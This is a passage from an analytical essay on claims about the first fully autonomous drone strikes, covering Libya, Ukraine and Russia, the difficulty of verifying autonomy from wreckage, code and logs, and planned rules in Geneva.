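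Some people in the industry spoke as if nobody had yet achieved full autonomy. In mid-2025 Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the drone company The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that he expected "singular demos" of it by the end of the year, and the newspaper said his company aimed to be the first to achieve it. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, based on more than a dozen interviews in 2026, concluded that no weapon yet handled navigation, detection, target selection and the strike "all in one package" without a pilot. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told the outlet that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see.

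This test is stricter than either definition of an autonomous strike, because neither requires a weapon to navigate by itself. One developer interviewed by Euromaidan Press, who goes by "Walrus", also disagreed with its headline. He said both sides "already have this capability" but did not use it widely. According to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, some makers acknowledge that their systems can already attack soldiers without human input.

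The Institute for the Study of War describes a Russian swarm drone that reportedly selects and strikes targets without an operator's approval and was launched 30 to 50 times a day in May 2025. That same month, a Ukrainian start-up announced the first autonomous missions of its GOGOL-M, a large drone that carries two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres. The institute considered the autonomy of these systems unclear because both sides were still testing them. Small Wars Journal discusses a later claim that ten Ukrainian drones selected and struck targets without oversight in a 2024 test.

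The evidence from 2025 and 2026 counts strongly against the idea that Scouts routinely hunted tanks by themselves in 2023, but only slightly against what Saker said, because surveys of normal practice would show little sign of a few attacks in a mode that crews did not yet trust. Someone probably tried the mode in combat, though it is harder to judge whether it worked as Saker described.

### Saker's later statements

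Saker spoke to Mozur and Satariano in 2024, mostly about a product other than the Scout. Each month the company was making 1,000 small circuit boards that let an FPV drone lock onto a target and finish the attack under jamming. Its chief executive, who gave only his first name, Viktor, said, "You just have to be precise with what you're going to hit." The New York Times confirmed videos of strikes with this technology, which provides only terminal guidance.

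Viktor also said that "in recent weeks" Saker had used a reconnaissance drone that identified targets with AI and then sent autonomous kamikaze drones to destroy them, in one case 40 kilometres away. This resembles the system the ministry approved in September 2023, but software does more of the work. He did not say whether a person approved the target before the kamikaze drones left. The reporters presented the attack as a step beyond Saker's earlier work. That is a little odd if a Scout had already found and bombed targets by itself the year before, though using two drones over a longer distance could also count as progress.

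Twist Robotics, a Lviv company whose web address is saker.airforce, now lists the Scout as its flagship product. Its profile on the business-networking site b2match, *Twist Robotics*, describes the drone as a platform for reconnaissance, strikes and relaying signals to FPV drones. The company claims to have developed the first mass-used terminal guidance for FPV drones and one of Ukraine's first systems for navigating by terrain, but the profile does not mention a first autonomous attack.

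The company's recent publicity is mainly about navigation. In January 2026 it said that drones with its navigation module had flown more than 500,000 kilometres, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian company Twist Robotics develops visual navigation system for drones* (2026). In March it presented a new drone, the Saker Hunter. The operator sets the route, and the Hunter flies it and returns without constant manual control, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils Saker Hunter drone with transport and strike capabilities* (2026).

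Saker neither repeated nor withdrew its October 2023 claim in any of these statements. Because the company lists its other firsts, it might be expected to mention the first autonomous strike in history, so the omission counts slightly against the claim. But Saker may have had other reasons for leaving it out, such as Ukraine's own restrictions or foreign partners' reluctance to buy from the maker of an autonomous weapon.

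## Three claimed firsts and the problem of verification

Here are the two claims side by side.

| | Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | Saker Scout in Ukraine, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the claim? | The UN Panel, in March 2021 | Saker, the manufacturer, in October 2023 |
| What did they stand to gain? | Little, since sending the drone broke the embargo either way | Sales and publicity, a month after official approval |
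| Who denied it? | STM, the manufacturer | Nobody directly, though Ukraine's official position is that it fields no such weapons |
| Was the weapon there? | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Did it strike? | Probably, but the Panel describes no particular Kargu-2 strike | Saker says so, but no date, place or unit is public |
| Was it out of an operator's control? | Unclear: it did not need a data link but may have had one | Unclear: it could work under jamming but may have had a link |
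| Did it choose the target? | The Panel implies this but does not state it | Saker's claim implies it, and the drone reportedly has a mode for it |
| Did anyone die? | Nobody has shown that a Kargu-2 killed anyone | No confirmed deaths, and the reported targets were vehicles |

The Panel that called the Kargu-2 autonomous was independent but worked mostly from a distance, while Saker, which made the claim about the Scout, was close to the units that flew it but had a product to sell. A convincing account would need both independence and access. The Ukrainian government is unlikely to confirm Saker's claim, because doing so would contradict the official position reported by Small Wars Journal, that Ukraine does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement.

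### The "Terminator mode" test

A third claim appeared on 10 June 2026, when Matthew Sparkes reported in New Scientist that autonomous drones had killed soldiers in a test two years earlier. The Oxford Internet Institute's short notice of the article, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), attributes the claim to a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry. That figure was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who spoke to the magazine at a press event the Ukrainian embassy hosted in London. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes him as a professional gamer and wealthy games entrepreneur who now has a drone start-up.

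By his account, the Ukrainian military ran the test near the cities of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, ten quadcopters were programmed to fly three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switch to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched the area for targets. Nobody could watch or stop them after that. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying there was "no connection to the drone at all", not even a video feed. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

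Kokhanovskyy is more explicit about the choice of target than the Panel or Saker. A crew that tells drones to destroy whatever they find in an area has not selected a target, so the attack would be autonomous under both the Pentagon's and the ICRC's definitions. Smith argues that people still decide that the drones may attack anything the software recognises in the area, but no longer decide whether to attack a particular soldier or truck. This is easier to justify on a stretch of the front emptied of civilians, where a commander can assume that anyone moving is hostile, than in a city.

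There is much less evidence that the drones killed anyone. No footage of the attack is public, and the deaths are inferred from bodies found afterwards, as PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* points out. Chasiv Yar was heavily contested, so artillery or piloted drones might have killed these soldiers, possibly before the test began. Footage of the same ground from just before the launch would make the inference much stronger. The number of deaths is also vague. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) gives Kokhanovskyy's "a couple of soldiers" as two, while dev.ua's article gives it as "several".

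It is also unclear how Kokhanovskyy knows about the test. PCWPlus reports that his current company, Aero Center, took no part in it but that he had first-hand information about the project. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* calls the drones "his aircraft" and says that his company has not repeated the trial. PCWPlus is probably right, because it explicitly distinguishes his company from the project, and someone summarizing in a hurry could easily assume that a drone maker was describing his own drones. The conflict remains unresolved, though, and it affects how reliable his account is. The drones' manufacturer would know how the software worked and might have kept its records, whereas someone from another company may only know what the crew told him.

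Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the story. According to dev.ua, he blames existing restrictions, such as Ukraine's ban on AI in the final stage of attacks on people, for the project going no further. He thinks the rules should change, and he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step. His case for changing the rules is stronger if the test succeeded and only the rules prevented another. One academic who commented on the test concluded nearly the opposite, that it must have shown the military advantage of keeping people in the loop.

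The reports describe the ban as current, so it may not have applied in 2024. If it did, the test broke it, and the government has a good reason not to confirm the test. The ban also seems to leave room for other autonomous attacks. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, Mykhailo Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, said in summer 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing AI that selects its own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea.

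### How one magazine reported three firsts

New Scientist reported a first autonomous strike in 2021, 2023 and 2026. The reports are compatible because each describes a different kind of first. The 2021 report described a possible first, saying that drones "may have attacked humans" autonomously in Libya. That case remained unproven, so the Scout became the first "confirmed" one in 2023. The 2026 report was of the first strike in which soldiers died. Nobody had established a death in Libya, and according to dev.ua, the magazine noted that the drones in the 2023 reports had attacked vehicles, not infantry.

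The 2023 claim is the weakest of these. If targets other than people count, the much older Harpy is also a candidate. The Scout could still be first among weapons that use machine learning, but the only confirmation came from Saker. *Line Crossed?* likewise says that a drone manufacturer "has confirmed" the 2024 test, but Kokhanovskyy was the source of that claim, so he could not also confirm it.

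The magazine's headlines also became more certain, although the evidence did not improve. In 2021 it wrote that drones "may have attacked" people, based on a report by UN investigators, and in 2026 that they "have killed" soldiers, based on the account of one man in the drone business.

Another claimed first followed in August 2026, when Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, described a Russian attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told him it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. She had to specify "Russian" and "civilian" because the drones in the 2024 test were Ukrainian and the dead were soldiers. The Zaporizhzhia case has far better physical evidence than the other three, which makes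 it useful for judging what investigators can establish.

### Why autonomy is hard to verify

Arthur Holland Michel described the difficulty of verification in his 2021 UNIDIR commentary on the Libyan claim. His first point was that witnesses on the ground could hardly have told whether the Kargu-2s had a link to an operator, because an autonomous drone looks the same as any other.

Holland Michel thought that arms companies' grand marketing claims about AI were often about as credible as a malign actor's denials that its weapons act without a person in the loop. STM made both kinds of statement, advertising an autonomous mode and then denying that anyone had used it in Libya. An investigator who trusts neither has to examine the weapon, but he warned that even its internal parts "won't always yield a clear picture" of what it can do. He concluded that any rule based on a broad definition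 of autonomy could be hard to enforce.

Much of this follows from autonomy being a software setting, which also means that an examination of a weapon may quickly go out of date. Small Wars Journal points out that a software update could greatly expand what a weapon can do within a week, but armies and regulators still treat weapons as unchanging throughout their service life.

The attacks in which a person had the least control are likely to leave the fewest records. When a pilot flies a drone, the data link carries video back to the crew, who can save it. A drone that attacks without a link may leave no operator's log or video feed, and Small Wars Journal warns that this makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. If the drone is a loitering munition, the explosion may also destroy any data stored on board.

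### What each kind of evidence could prove

The Zaporizhzhia investigation shows how much wreckage and onboard memory can reveal. About six small Russian Molniya drones attacked the petrol station, and one killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators found that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that each carried a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer from the American company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the computer used in the attack was not encrypted, so they could see the terrain images the drone used to stay on course. They could also read code showing which kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks.

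Bondar called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, but the module alone proves little about target selection. Smith writes that Ukrainian companies use Jetson modules in drones that only follow a target a person has picked (terminal guidance). The missing antennas are better evidence, because without an antenna no pilot could have used radio to watch the video or lock the drone onto a target in flight. Investigators would also have to rule out a fibre-optic cable, which some pilots in this war use instead of radio.

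Radio recordings have the same limitation. According to Meduza, none of the drones in the group was transmitting. If the recordings are complete, they show that no drone was sending video back by radio, but a drone can fly without transmitting towards a target that someone loaded into it before launch. The forces under attack are the most likely to hold such recordings, since they listen for drones to jam them. Haftar's side might have had some from Libya, but it stopped answering the Panel's questions.

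The code is the best evidence in the Zaporizhzhia case, and it partly resolves Holland Michel's doubts about hardware. Investigators could read in it what the drone was able to recognise, without relying on any Russian statement. But the code is evidence only of what the drone could do. Russian operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station and choose the exact object to hit there, "most likely" propane tanks according to the experts and officials Kramer interviewed. It crashed into a wall on the way and exploded. The software therefore did not select the three people who died, and the drone may not have hit anything the software had selected.

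*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) and Meduza both called the drone fully autonomous, but this is doubtful under the Pentagon's definition. That definition allows a semi-autonomous weapon to engage a specific group of targets that an operator has chosen, and the tanks at one petrol station look a lot like such a group. The case for calling the drone autonomous is stronger under the ICRC's definition, because anything that looked like a propane tank would have triggered the strike. Even investigators who had the drone's code could disagree about which category it belongs in.

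The public also depends on Ukraine, a party to the war, for most of these findings. Ukrainian officials showed New York Times reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia identified the modules from the newspaper's photographs. But Kramer's account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, and Meduza noted that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Russia could also prevent others from obtaining this kind of evidence by encrypting the code in its next batch of drones.

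Investigators of the earlier claims would have found it harder to obtain wreckage. Haftar's troops were retreating, so any remains of a Kargu-2 probably ended up on ground held by the GNA, whose side had launched it. In the 2024 test, the debris would have fallen among Russian troops. A Scout drops its bombs and can fly home, leaving only fragments at the target. Its memory may well survive, but the Ukrainian unit that flew it would have it.

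The code leaves open who chose the target. Mission logs could settle this, and no other single record would be as useful. A good log would record the crew's instructions before launch, the mode they chose, each object the software detected and the moment it decided to attack. But only the unit and perhaps the manufacturer would have the log, and they could edit it before showing it to anyone.

Video is better for establishing what the drone hit and whether anyone died. A second drone filmed the Bumblebee's impact at Borysivka, for example, and similar footage from Chasiv Yar would have settled whether the quadcopters killed the soldiers. But film of an explosion cannot show whether a person or the software picked the target. Footage from the attacking drone's camera might show this, if the software marked the objects it recognised and someone recovered the recording.

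The remaining evidence is testimony from the operators, who know what they told the drone to do. Several matching accounts, taken separately, would be strong evidence, but Kokhanovskyy's is a single account and, if PCWPlus is right, comes from outside the company involved. The crew may also prefer to stay silent if the attack broke their government's rules. For most of this evidence, an outsider needs either the cooperation of the army that launched the drone or an intact, readable drone that its enemy has captured.

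### The rules planned in Geneva

Any international rule on autonomous weapons will face the same difficulty. On 21 November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva, governments agreed to start developing such rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference did not agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

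The experts can build on three years of earlier work by a group of government experts, which adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript (2026). A draft from that work, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The word "can" makes this a definition of capability, like the Pentagon's. Inspectors could in principle check whether a weapon meets it by testing the weapon or reading its code, without reconstructing any particular attack.

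ThePrint reports that the draft also proposes a standard for use, "context appropriate human judgment and control". Checking whether a given strike met it would require knowing what the crew did before and during the strike, and no outsider has established that for Libya or Chasiv Yar. Even the full facts might not settle whether the standard was met. Smith calls the Pentagon's similar phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", elastic enough to cover a person who designs the mission and leaves the individual targets to the software. A defender of the "Terminator mode" test could say that the commander used such judgment in choosing an area with only Russian soldiers in it.

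States could make rules checkable by agreeing on how to test these weapons. An article in Small Wars Journal recommends international standards for testing, evaluation and accountability instead of a binding ban, arguing that adversaries would probably ignore or get around a ban. The main objection follows from the article's own point about updates, since a drone that passes its test one week may run different software the next.

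Traceability would help more with particular attacks. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants in the talks complained that the draft left out wording on traceability that states had agreed earlier. In practice, traceability could require a crew to save its settings before launch and the drone to record what it detects. The settings would survive even if the drone exploded out of contact. But the army that carried out the attack would keep the records, and if it had broken the rules, it would have good reason to lose or alter them. Traceability would therefore help an army that wants to investigate itself more than it would help a body like the Panel. Russia and the United States both oppose new binding rules, so outsiders are unlikely to get a right to inspect the records soon.

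Some participants also wanted an explicit ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Captured drones might make such a ban easier to check than a general rule on human control, because investigators could look for people among the objects the software was trained to attack, much as they found propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia. They would still have to determine whether a drone recognises people in order to attack them or to avoid them.
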